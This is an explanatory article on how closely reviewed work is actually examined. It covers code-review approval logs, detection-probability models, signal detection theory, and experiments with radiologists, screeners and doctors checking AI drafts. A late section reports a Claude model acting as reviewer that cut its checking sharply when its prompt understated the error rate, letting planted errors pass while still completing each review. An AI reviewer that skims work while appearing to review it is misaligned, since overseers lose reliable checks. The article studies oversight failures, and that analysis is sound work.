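# Nominal and effective review coverage: how closely reviewed work is examined

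## What a review record shows and what it leaves out

Review coverage is the share of an organisation's work that someone has checked before it is used. A company whose AI systems write much of its code can report this figure as a sign that people still supervise that work, but the figure doesn't measure how closely anyone looked.

Suppose an AI coding tool writes a 120-line change to the refund page of an online shop, and the shop requires two approvals. Ruth reads the change for forty minutes and approves it. Daniel opens it, scrolls to the bottom and approves it after ten seconds. The two approvals look the same in the log except for the name and time, and anyone who later counts reviews will count both.

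The gap between how much work is recorded as reviewed and how closely it is read matters more as output grows. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI can write code faster than people can review it. If a team's output doubles while its reading hours stay fixed, the team can leave half the work unreviewed, which lowers the coverage figure, or spend half as long on each item, which leaves the figure unchanged.

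### How an approval enters the record

The problem is easy to see in software development because the tools log every approval. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the review process on GitHub, a website where teams store code and work on it together. The author makes changes on a separate line of work called a branch, saves them in steps called commits, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the project. Colleagues then see a description, the results of automated tests and a diff, which displays the changed lines. They discuss the changes, the author revises them, and someone merges them.

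According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer finishes a review by choosing to comment, approve, or request changes. Administrators can, and often do, require an approval before code is merged.

The record of an approval contains little information. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the reference for programmers who want to extract these records, gives a sample approval with the reviewer's account, the word "APPROVED", the time of submission, an identifier for the commit and a line of text, but no start time or duration. The text is optional for an approval but required when a reviewer comments or requests changes. Approving therefore requires the least from the reviewer, although it is the decision that lets code through. An approval with no comment or question attached, a *silent approval*, is a valid entry. In a book chapter on its own review practice,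 Google describes a reviewer's approval as a permissions "bit", meaning that it is either set or not set.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that tie an approval to specific code. If the code underneath the pull request changes after the review, the approval lapses and someone has to approve the work again. Nothing in the sample record similarly ties the approval to how much the reviewer read.

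A review record can contain some evidence of reading. A comment on line 87 shows that the reviewer got that far, although reviewers also read lines without commenting on them. GitHub's *Giving reviews* describes a "Viewed" box that a reviewer can tick for each file, with a progress bar for the whole pull request. *Mark changes to files as "reviewed" in merge requests*, a planning note from GitHub's rival GitLab that compares competing products, lists these ticks as invisible to other people. Even a visible tick would not prove that the reviewer had read the file.

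### Terms for coverage, depth and detection

*Nominal review coverage* is the share of items with a recorded review. If a team merges 100 pull requests and 95 have a recorded approval, nominal coverage is 95%. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) define coverage this way in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* and distinguish it from participation, the degree to which reviewers get involved.

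Even a simple count of reviewed changes depends on whose approval qualifies. McIntosh and colleagues regard a change approved only by its author as essentially unreviewed, since the author already thought the code was ready when submitting it. That rule is harder to apply to AI-written code. A developer who tells a coding agent what to build and then approves the output could be considered either the author or an independent reviewer, and Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, consider both readings defensible. Organisations may also mean different things by a review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each sampled AI output and what kind of review it received. They warn that figures will be hard to compare if one company counts a quick glance and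 another a detailed audit.

*Detection probability* is the chance that a given review catches a given kind of defect when the defect is there. If Ruth would notice a wrong currency symbol in nine out of ten changes that contained one, her detection probability for that defect is 0.9 and her *miss rate* is 0.1. For a subtler defect, her detection probability in the same forty minutes might be 0.3, so a reviewer has no single figure. The log doesn't show these probabilities, because an approval without comments could come from an excellent reviewer who read clean code or an inattentive reviewer who would have approved anything. An *escaped defect* is one that gets past review, whether or not anyone finds it later.

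*Effective review coverage* is the average detection probability over all items, counting unreviewed items as zero. If each of the 95 reviews in the earlier example of 100 pull requests had a one-in-ten chance of catching a particular kind of defect, effective coverage for that defect would be 9.5%, while the team would report 95% coverage for the month.

*Inspection depth* is how much of an item a reviewer examined, and how closely. Inspection is incomplete both when a reviewer studies only 60 of the 120 lines and when a reviewer skims all 120. In its guide for reviewers, Google asks them to look at every line assigned to them and make sure they understand what all the code is doing, but lets them scan some things, such as data files and generated code. Scanning suits files that a build tool generates mechanically from a specification, but it is poorly suited to a language model's output,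 because a model can make a new mistake each time it writes.

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish depth, which is the attention a reviewer applies, from effectiveness, which is how well the review catches problems. For example, a newcomer can read every line with great care and still be unlikely to spot a security hole.

*Review rate* is the amount of material examined per unit of time. Ruth spent forty minutes on 120 lines, a rate of 180 lines an hour. Daniel's ten seconds give a rate of 43,200, which is too fast for anyone to read code. Real logs seldom allow this calculation, because reviewers do not record how long they spend. McIntosh and colleagues had to use the time between the upload of a change and its approval. They called a change hastily reviewed if that interval implied more than 200 lines an hour, which for the refund change means any approval within 36 minutes. But if Daniel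 spends his ten seconds on the change five hours after it is uploaded, the implied rate is only 24 lines an hour, and his review appears slower than Ruth's. McIntosh and colleagues knew about this weakness and described their measure as conservative, because any approval it flags was certainly rushed, but it can miss other rushed approvals.

*Batch size* is the amount of material a reviewer gets in one review or session. The refund change is a batch of 120 lines, and ten pull requests of that length in one sitting make a batch of 1,200. Google's chapter puts the general limit for a "small" change at about 200 lines. Batch size can grow while the review rate stays the same, as when a reviewer reads at a steady 180 lines an hour all afternoon.

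*Rubber-stamping* is approving items without examining them enough to have a real chance of finding a defect. Newman and colleagues describe it as approving pull requests as a formality. Daniel's approval is an example if nothing else explains it. The definition depends on the chance of finding a defect rather than the time spent, so ten seconds on a one-word spelling correction is a proper review, while forty minutes spread over 10,000 lines may well be rubber-stamping.

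### Three ways a review can fail

Suppose a shop's refund code checks whether an order has already been refunded, pays the customer, and then marks the order as refunded. If a customer clicks twice within a second, both clicks can pass the check before the order is marked, and the shop pays twice. An approval of this code could come about in quite different ways.

Daniel never read the payment lines. Extra time could fix this, but only if he spent it on the part he skipped. A conscientious reviewer can make the same mistake on a very long change by reading the first files properly but not the last ones.

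Ruth read the payment lines but did not recognise the fault in them. Each line is correct on its own, but they are in the wrong order. More time would prevent only some failures of this kind. With ten more minutes, she might have asked herself what happens when two requests arrive together. If she has never come across that kind of fault, she would probably still miss it after an hour. In that case, she needs a colleague who knows payment systems, or a test that sends two requests at once.

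AI-written code may make failures to recognise more common. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from practitioners' blog and forum posts. They suggest that faults are harder to spot in code that looks clean and idiomatic, and that such code also tempts reviewers to read less closely, which adds failures to look. They also suggest that because no person decided why AI-written code takes the form it does, reviewers have no purpose to check it against and may miss faults even at full effort. They present these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

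A third reviewer, Ines, spots the double payment and approves the change anyway. Perhaps the release is due that evening, the author is her manager, or she assumes somebody will fix it next week. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". More reading time would not help Ines, because she already knows what is wrong and fails to act on it. A flexible deadline or the standing to say no might help her.

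Approving an imperfect change is often sensible, though. According to Google's chapter, engineers there should approve a change that improves the project's code as a whole, even if it isn't perfect. Many reviewers comment and approve at the same time, trusting the author to make the corrections before merging. That works for a clumsy variable name, but a fault that pays customers twice should stop the merge.

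The approvals from Ines, Ruth and Daniel look the same in the log unless Ines left a comment. If a shop discovers the double payments a month later and tells its reviewers to slow down, that addresses the problem with Daniel's review and may help with Ruth's, but it does nothing about Ines's.

### Review for purposes other than catching errors

According to the chapter, Google values review more for keeping code understandable to other engineers, now and as the codebase grows, than for catching errors, because people read code many more times than they write it. The chapter also credits review with keeping style consistent, teaching authors and reviewers new techniques, and persuading engineers that code belongs to the team. The discussion stays on file, so an engineer puzzled by an old decision can look up the reasons for it.

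Review also determines who is responsible for a piece of work. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes it as a long-standing way to distribute responsibility within a team, and notes that automated tools can do some of the evaluation but cannot take responsibility. A company could therefore have good reason to want a person's name on a change even if an automated checker found more faults than a human reviewer.

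Because reviews serve several purposes, a fast approval is not always a fault. Google requires a review even for a rollback, which undoes an earlier change and returns the code to a known state, so the reviewer has little to find. Most changes at Google have only one reviewer, but a change that needs more than one approval usually gets them in two steps. A colleague first checks the code for correctness. The owner of that part of the codebase then considers whether the change belongs there and will be easy to maintain, without going through every line again. The log of such a review can show one long reading and one short one, as it did for Ruth and Daniel. If Daniel owns the refund page and knew that Ruth had been through the code, his quick approval is less worrying, though ten seconds is very little time to judge even whether a change belongs.

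Rushing a review harms some of its purposes more than others. Daniel's quick approval satisfies the rule requiring two approvals, and the shop has a second person to call when customers start receiving double refunds. But he learned nothing about how the refund page works, so if Ruth leaves the company, nobody there will know.

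## Mathematical models of time and detection

Effective review coverage depends on detection probabilities, which review logs do not contain. Mathematical models can estimate these probabilities from the time a reviewer spends, which an organisation could measure. The standard model dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy had to find submarines with a limited number of ships and aircraft. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set out the theory, and researchers later applied it to factory inspectors and then to people checking AI output.

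### Deriving the detection curve

Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, starts with eye movements. A person scanning a scene looks at one spot for a quarter to half a second, then jumps to another, and sees nothing during the jump. Let g be the chance that a single glimpse finds the target. The chance that it misses is 1 − g, and if every glimpse lands at random, the chance that n glimpses all miss is (1 − g)^n. When g is small, this is very nearly e^(−ng), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of finding the target within n glimpses is about 1 − e^(−ng).

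Minutes are easier to work with than glimpses. Suppose Ruth makes three glimpses a second, and each has a one-in-900 chance of landing on the defect. She will need 900 glimpses on average, or five minutes. If T is this mean time, her chance of reaching the defect within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives Koopman's version for an aircraft, which divides a random flight path into short pieces, multiplies together the chances of missing the target on each, and produces the same curve.

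A reviewer has to reach a defect and then recognise it. Colin Drury, who studied industrial inspection, modelled both steps in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). He measured how well inspectors found known faults in sheets of glass and, separately, how well they judged whether a small dot met the required standard. He then used the two results to predict performance in the factory. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that the combined model's predictions correlated with actual performance at above 0.8 in all but one case across 11 data sets.

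If q is the chance that a reviewer recognises a defect once she has seen it, her detection probability after t minutes is:

p(t) = q(1 − e^(−t/T))

With q = 0.8 and T = 5 minutes, values chosen for illustration, a ten-minute review has a 0.69 chance of catching the defect, a five-minute review 0.51, and a one-minute review 0.15. Daniel's ten-second review has a 0.03 chance. Ruth's forty-minute review has a 0.80 chance, the most she can reach, because further reading can't help with the fifth of defects she would not recognise. The model doesn't cover Ines, who recognised the fault and approved the change anyway.

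Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989), in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, fitted a curve of this type to 188 tests in an Israeli packing house, each with 1,000 oranges. Inspectors removed 46% of the seriously defective oranges when they had 3.6 minutes per 1,000, and 72% when they had 13.9 minutes. They removed 14% and 38% of the slightly defective ones in the same times. The fitted curves came within about four percentage points of these averages, and they imply that slight defects took roughly three times as long to find as serious ones. T therefore depends on the defect as well as the reviewer. Within one change, T can be short for a wrong currency symbol and long for a double payment.

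The orange curves are less reliable for very short inspections. When extended to zero time, the curve for serious defects still gives a 24% chance of removal, which cannot be right. A formula that fits reviews of several minutes may also be wrong for reviews of ten seconds.

### Random and orderly reading

Most code reviewers start near the top and work down, which should be more efficient than looking at lines at random. In a perfectly orderly search, the chance of success rises in proportion to effort until the searcher has covered everything once. Morse calculates that the searcher is then certain to have found the target, while a random searcher who has made the same effort has a 63% chance, having looked at some places twice and others not at all. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats orderly search as the upper bound on an inspector's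 real performance and random search as the lower bound.

Orderly reading loses much of this advantage when one look is not enough to notice the defect. The U.S. Coast Guard calculates that a searcher who has a 50% chance of detecting the target on each pass, but can make two passes for the same total effort, has a 75% chance of success. With a 25% chance per pass and four passes, the chance is 68%, close to the 63% for random search. Subtle faults in code are probably similar, since a reader can go over the right line several times before noticing the fault. The random-search curve is therefore a reasonable approximation for subtle defects even when the reviewer is methodical.

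### Choosing a speed limit

In this model, the chance of detection rises smoothly with review time, so no particular speed separates safe reviews from unsafe ones. The first minute of review adds 15 percentage points to that chance and the tenth adds about two. For the refund change, McIntosh and colleagues' threshold of 200 lines an hour corresponds to a 36-minute review, but the model gives almost the same detection probability at 35 minutes as at 37. The right speed limit for an organisation depends on the cost of a missed defect compared with the cost of a reviewer's time. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives working speeds for inspectors by balancing those two costs.

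Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does a similar calculation for people who check AI drafts. In the main example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find a defect and ten more to repair it, while a missed defect wastes 600 minutes later. If 10% of drafts contain a defect, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each. If only 1% do, 50 seconds is enough, and below 0.85% checking isn't worth the time. The share of drafts that go out with a defect is 0.85% at both error rates. In this range, a better AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the checker spends less time on each draft.

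A model with a different detection curve gives a similarly wide range of worthwhile speeds. McCann's *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* models code inspections in which the share of defects found falls in a straight line as inspectors prepare faster. Using simulated data based on a confidential Lockheed Martin project, McCann calculates that costs are lowest at about 91 lines per labour hour. But inspections at any speed between about 6 and 1,306 lines per labour hour save more in testing and repairs than they cost.

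Changes other than a speed limit can also improve detection. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* distinguishes changes of pace, which trade speed against accuracy, from changes to the system of work, which can improve both. If the refund change came with a clear description and a test for repeated clicks, Ruth might reach the fault sooner, which would raise her chance of catching it at every review length.

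### Dividing an hour among ten changes

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and ten changes that are equally likely to contain a defect. She can spend six minutes on each, or spend twelve minutes on each of five and approve the rest unread. With q = 0.8 and T = 5, reading all ten quickly is better. Six minutes gives a detection probability of 0.56 on every change, so effective coverage is 56%. Twelve minutes gives 0.73 on the five changes she reads and zero on the others, so effective coverage is 36%.

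This follows from diminishing returns. The first six minutes on a change add more than the next six, so moving time from a change she has already studied to one she has not opened raises the average. The U.S. Coast Guard finds the same when it divides a fixed search effort over an area of sea. Under its standard curve for visual search, covering the whole area gives a 47% chance of success, while putting the same effort into half of it gives 39.5%. If the detector's success rises linearly with effort, both plans give 50%.

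Code may not fit this pattern, because a reviewer often has to understand a change before she can find anything wrong with it. Suppose the first five minutes go entirely on working out what the code is for. Six minutes then leaves one minute of useful search, and twelve minutes leaves seven. The better plan is now the one that leaves half the changes unread:

| Plan for the hour | Nominal coverage | Effective coverage, search starts at once | Effective coverage, after five minutes of comprehension |
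|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on all ten changes | 100% | 56% | 15% |
| Twelve minutes on five changes | 50% | 36% | 30% |

If two more changes arrived and she divided the hour equally among all twelve, each would get five minutes. Nominal coverage would be 100%, but she would have no chance of catching any problems.

Whether thin coverage wastes a reviewer's time therefore depends on the shape of the curve at its start. A brief look at everything is a sensible use of limited time if detection begins immediately, but many brief looks will find very little if the reviewer has to understand the work first. The five-minute delay is an assumption, and the real delay probably varies a great deal, from almost nothing for a spelling correction to an hour for an unfamiliar payment system. McCann's straight line also implies a delay. Taken literally, it gives no detection on a 120-line change until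 inspectors have spent about 5.4 minutes of labour on it, but McCann warns that a straight line is a poor guide near its ends.

The comparison also changes if some items are riskier than others. Morse gives an example with four sites that have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of holding the target. When search effort is limited, the best plan is to search only the two most likely sites, even though a little searching at any site could find the target. A reviewer who knows that one change handles refunds and nine others fix spelling should not give all ten equal time.

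### How expectations affect approval

The recognition chance q also varies, even for the same reviewer and the same defect. *Signal detection theory* explains why by treating a reviewer's readiness to object as separate from her ability to distinguish faulty and sound code. In this model, every passage she reads arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty passages arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since sound code can look odd and faulty code can look fine. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which she objects. *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed* (Kee, 2017) describes the two resulting errors as a miss, when the observer mistakes a target for something harmless, and a false detection, when the reverse happens.

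Suppose suspicion follows a bell curve for both faulty and sound passages, and the averages are two standard deviations apart. A reviewer who expects half the passages to be faulty will make the fewest mistakes with a criterion midway between the averages. She will catch 84% of the faults she looks at and object to 16% of the sound passages. If she expects one passage in a hundred to be faulty, she will make the fewest mistakes with a much higher criterion, but she will catch only 10% of the faults she looks at and object to about one sound passage in 2,000. Her sensitivity is the same in both cases, but the chance that a ten-minute review catches a defect falls from 0.73 to 0.08, and a reviewer who expects no errors at all will approve everything.

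This calculation assumes that a needless objection is as bad as a missed fault. If a miss is 99 times worse, the best criterion moves back to the midpoint for a reviewer who expects one fault in a hundred. Approving nearly everything can therefore be reasonable when faults are rare and do little harm, but not when a fault means paying customers twice.

The theory has some support from industrial work. Embrey (1976) found that a version in which the two groups have different spreads fitted the results of people inspecting photographs of nuclear particles. But the orange inspectors performed about equally well whether 10% or 50% of the fruit was defective. Nobody had told them the rate, and even 10% is high, so that result is weak evidence about reviewers who rarely see an error.

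Expecting few defects can also make a reviewer stop looking sooner. In Lijo's example, a checker who believes that 1% of drafts contain a defect, when the true figure is 10%, spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12 minutes. The share of drafts that go out with a defect rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the harm from those defects is included. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, and in none when told the true rate.

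### Volume and reviewing capacity

The models above start with a fixed amount of reviewing time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks when an institution has enough of it, and proposes that careful review of everything is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. A team with 40 reviewing hours a week can handle 100 changes that need 24 minutes each. At 200 changes a week, it has half the time it needs. If the load keeps growing, hiring helps only for a while. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

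Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. It doesn't specify how much detection falls once the load exceeds capacity. If the reviewer with ten changes had needed twelve minutes for each, she would have had half the necessary time under every plan in the table, yet effective coverage ranged from 15% to 56%. The condition also takes the required depth as given, although choosing that depth means choosing a point on the detection curve. And a team can have enough reviewer hours to satisfy the condition while its reviewers spend those hours on something else; Daniel, for example, may have had plenty of time to read the refund change.

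Naito also points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. Suppose 5% of a company's 1,000 monthly outputs are defective and its reviewers spend six minutes on each output. With the earlier values of q and T, and no comprehension delay, they catch 28 of the 50 defects and miss 22. If output doubles and they spend three minutes on each item, they catch 36 of 100 and miss 64. A manager who counts only reported defects will see an increase from 28 to 36 and may conclude that review has improved.

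### Adding a second reviewer

The refund page needed two approvals. If one reviewer has detection probability p1 and the other p2, the chance that at least one of them catches a defect is:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

If two reviewers miss defects independently, the chance that both miss a given defect is the product of their miss rates. If each catches 70% of defects, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and together they catch 91%. Independence means that a defect the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second to catch. If both miss exactly the same defects, the pair catches 70%, the same as one reviewer alone.

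Two people can search separately and still miss the same kinds of defects. Suppose Ruth and a colleague with the same training each read a change for ten minutes, and both are unable to recognise the same fifth of defects. Each has a 0.69 chance of catching a defect, so the formula gives 0.90 for the pair. The true figure is 0.79, because the second reading helps only with defects they can recognise. Ruth would have the same 0.79 chance if she read alone for twenty minutes.

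Two reviewers can catch more defects than they would if their misses were independent. If Ruth's colleague were a payments specialist who caught every defect that Ruth missed, the pair would catch everything, even if each caught only 70% alone. A second reviewer may also read less carefully because someone else has already approved the change, which lowers p2. Estimating a pair's detection rate therefore requires data on which defects each reviewer misses, as well as how many.

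## Experiments that changed reading speed, case order or expectations

The models predict that reviewers catch fewer errors when they spend less time or expect fewer errors. Workplace records are a weak test of this because people tend to read easy items quickly and hard items slowly, so fast and slow reviews differ in difficulty as well as speed. In an experiment, the researcher sets the reading speed, the order of the cases or the number of errors to find. Many of these experiments come from medical imaging, where biopsies and later scans can reveal what a reader missed.

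### CT scans at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested reading speed in a 2015 pilot study at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey. According to Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma*, a specialist with more than 25 years' experience chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The team sorted the scans into four levels of difficulty and measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report one. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

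The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. If speed made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (P = .032).

The detection curve gives a similar result. If every scan contained one serious finding and the radiologists recognised everything they reached, halving the time would raise a 10% miss rate to 32%. If only half the scans contained a serious finding, the rate of major misses would rise from 10% to 22% of cases. The observed 27% lies between the two, but many other curves would also fit results at only two speeds.

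The size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if the 120 readings were independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. They were not fully independent, because the same five radiologists made all of them. Four of the five made more major misses at the faster speed. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, four or more would have done worse about 19% of the time. The fifth may have had time to spare at their normal pace, or may have been lucky over 12 scans.

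The radiologists also had no choice about the pace. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya says that radiologists are under pressure to raise their productivity by reading more. A radiologist under that pressure in ordinary work can hurry through the simple scans and slow down for a puzzling one, and would probably miss less than if they worked at double speed throughout. But the pressure at work lasts all day, while each person in the experiment did only 12 fast readings.

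### Mammograms in forward and reverse order

Reviewers may also become less careful during a session even when nobody hurries them. Psychologists call a fall in detection over time on a task a *vigilance decrement*. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, looked for one in England's breast screening programme, where two readers examine the same batch of mammograms from about 40 women. If both readers start at the top of the batch, both are most tired when they reach the last women. The researchers had one reader work through the batch backwards, so that each reader would be fresh for the cases the other reached late.

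Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering nearly 1.2 million women, to be examined by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% in the same order. The share of women recalled for further tests and the rate at which the two readers disagreed also hardly differed.

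Three years of workplace records from eight centres had implied that examining cases in opposite orders might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women. This did not work when the researchers tried it, and the upper limit of the trial's 95% confidence interval was one extra cancer for every 2,500 women.

The readers' decisions did change over the course of a batch. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned, the first reader wanted to recall 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth position. Cancer detection by that reader did not decline measurably, and the data make it unlikely that the odds of finding a cancer fell by more than about 7%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that screening readers may start with such a low threshold for recall that raising it removes mostly false alarms. A manager who saw only that reviewers raised fewer objections late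 in a session could wrongly conclude that they were missing more faults.

These readers were specialists who each read at least 5,000 cases a year, and a batch of 40 takes them 20 to 30 minutes. Laboratory studies suggest that vigilance usually stops declining after 25 to 35 minutes, so some sessions may have been too short to show the full decline. The researchers let the centres decide working hours, breaks and reading speed. Their result applies to the order of cases within a batch of ordinary length, so it does not cover a reviewer in the sixth hour of approving pull requests.

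Taylor-Phillips, Markus Elze and colleagues had earlier reanalysed six laboratory studies, and the results for longer sessions were less reassuring. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session in the four studies that recorded it. In the three studies with the longest sessions, of 60 to 100 cases, readers either found a smaller share of the abnormalities as they went on or correctly cleared a larger share of the normal cases. Readers showed no such change in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, and their detection improved in the set of 27.

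The researchers in these studies did not assign the faster pace, so it may not have caused the missed abnormalities. Practice alone can make people faster. The researchers also warned that the readers may have been adapting to test sets with far more abnormal cases than they would see at work, in which case the changes would not carry over to a hospital.

### Targets that seldom appear

How often errors occur can affect how well people find them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*.

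When errors are rarer, reviewers can miss a larger share of them but still miss fewer in total. At those miss rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500, but only 3 if there were 10. The number of targets falls to a fiftieth and the number of misses to about a twelfth. If code reviewers behave the same way, an AI system that makes fewer mistakes will still have fewer faults missed in review, but the number missed will fall by a smaller proportion than the number made.

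*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In signal detection terms, people raised their criterion when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The average criterion shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate, because shifts tended to be bigger in smaller studies, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

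Professional training does not seem to prevent the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that both radiologists and American airport screeners are susceptible. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their normal work by slipping 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the screening queue of a 14-person hospital practice over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

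The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those seven were visible to a specialist who expected to find cancer.

The clinic and the session differed in other ways, however. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were taking part in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. The radiologists called 27% of the normal mammograms abnormal in the session and 20% in the clinic. In the bell-curve model, a change of criterion that produced this drop would raise the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, well short of the clinic's 30%, so the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic. But with only 50 normal mammograms, the false-alarm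 figures are imprecise, and a change of criterion could still explain the whole difference in miss rates.

How often each kind of target appears may matter as well as the overall rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. If rarity explains even part of the difference, a reviewer who regularly finds small mistakes in AI-written code could still overlook a rare security fault.

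### Why people miss rare targets

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that when targets are rare, people raise their criterion for saying a target is present and give up searching sooner. In the detection formula, the higher criterion lowers q, the chance of recognising a defect, and the shorter search reduces t.

There is evidence that people cut their searches short when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers look at fewer objects in each image under these conditions. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people responded faster when targets were rare and could correct many of the resulting misses if the experiment let them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), attributed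 most misses to lapses of attention. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the problem, including making people wait before they answered and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped: short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each response whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. The failure of the enforced wait suggests that haste is not the whole explanation, so a minimum review time could fail to improve reviews. Daniel, who approved the refund change after ten seconds, could leave it open for ten minutes and read no more of it.

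### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo changed the expected error rate while keeping the drafts the same. Each reviewer was a separate session of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked a one-page financial brief drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures, three for each of three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some briefs and counted the lookups.

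One test fixed the number of lookups. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. On its first lookup, the model picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would predict. Across the tests with at least one lookup, it caught 89% of the errors where the wrong figure belonged to another company in the brief, which meant the same number appeared twice on the page. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds.

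In another test, Lijo let the model choose how much to check and varied the error rate stated in its prompt. The true error rate was 30% (12 of the 40 drafts).

| Error rate stated in the prompt | Average lookups per draft | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | About 9 | 12 of 12 |
| 3% | 1.85 | 3 of 12 |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified | 2.05 | 5 of 12 |

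With the plain 3% figure, the model made no lookup in 29 of 40 reviews. Across the three versions of the prompt, 16 errors escaped, all in reviews where the model never opened a line that would have exposed the error. Whenever it opened such a line, it corrected the figure. Counted by completed reviews, nominal coverage was 100% in every row of the table, but the chance of catching an error ranged from 25% to 100%.

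The added instruction made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the instruction, the model called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600, so skipping the check saved time on average. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of an error meant an expected loss of 18. In a separate test with truthful error rates between 2% and 30% or more, the model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although Lijo's own theory predicted that lookups would increase gradually with the error rate. A company that gives an AI reviewer an error rate that is slightly too low could therefore lose nearly all of its checking at once.

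The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who may ignore or disbelieve a stated error rate. Lijo tested one reviewing model on one kind of document, and all the errors were planted. Lijo had planned to compare them with natural errors, but the drafting model made none in 140 briefs.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending" (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts contained errors, which epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

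The doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one addressed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. They failed to fix about 67% of the faulty drafts, so they must have edited another fifth to a third without correcting the error. An edit is better evidence of reading than a silent approval, but here doctors often edited a draft and still missed the error.

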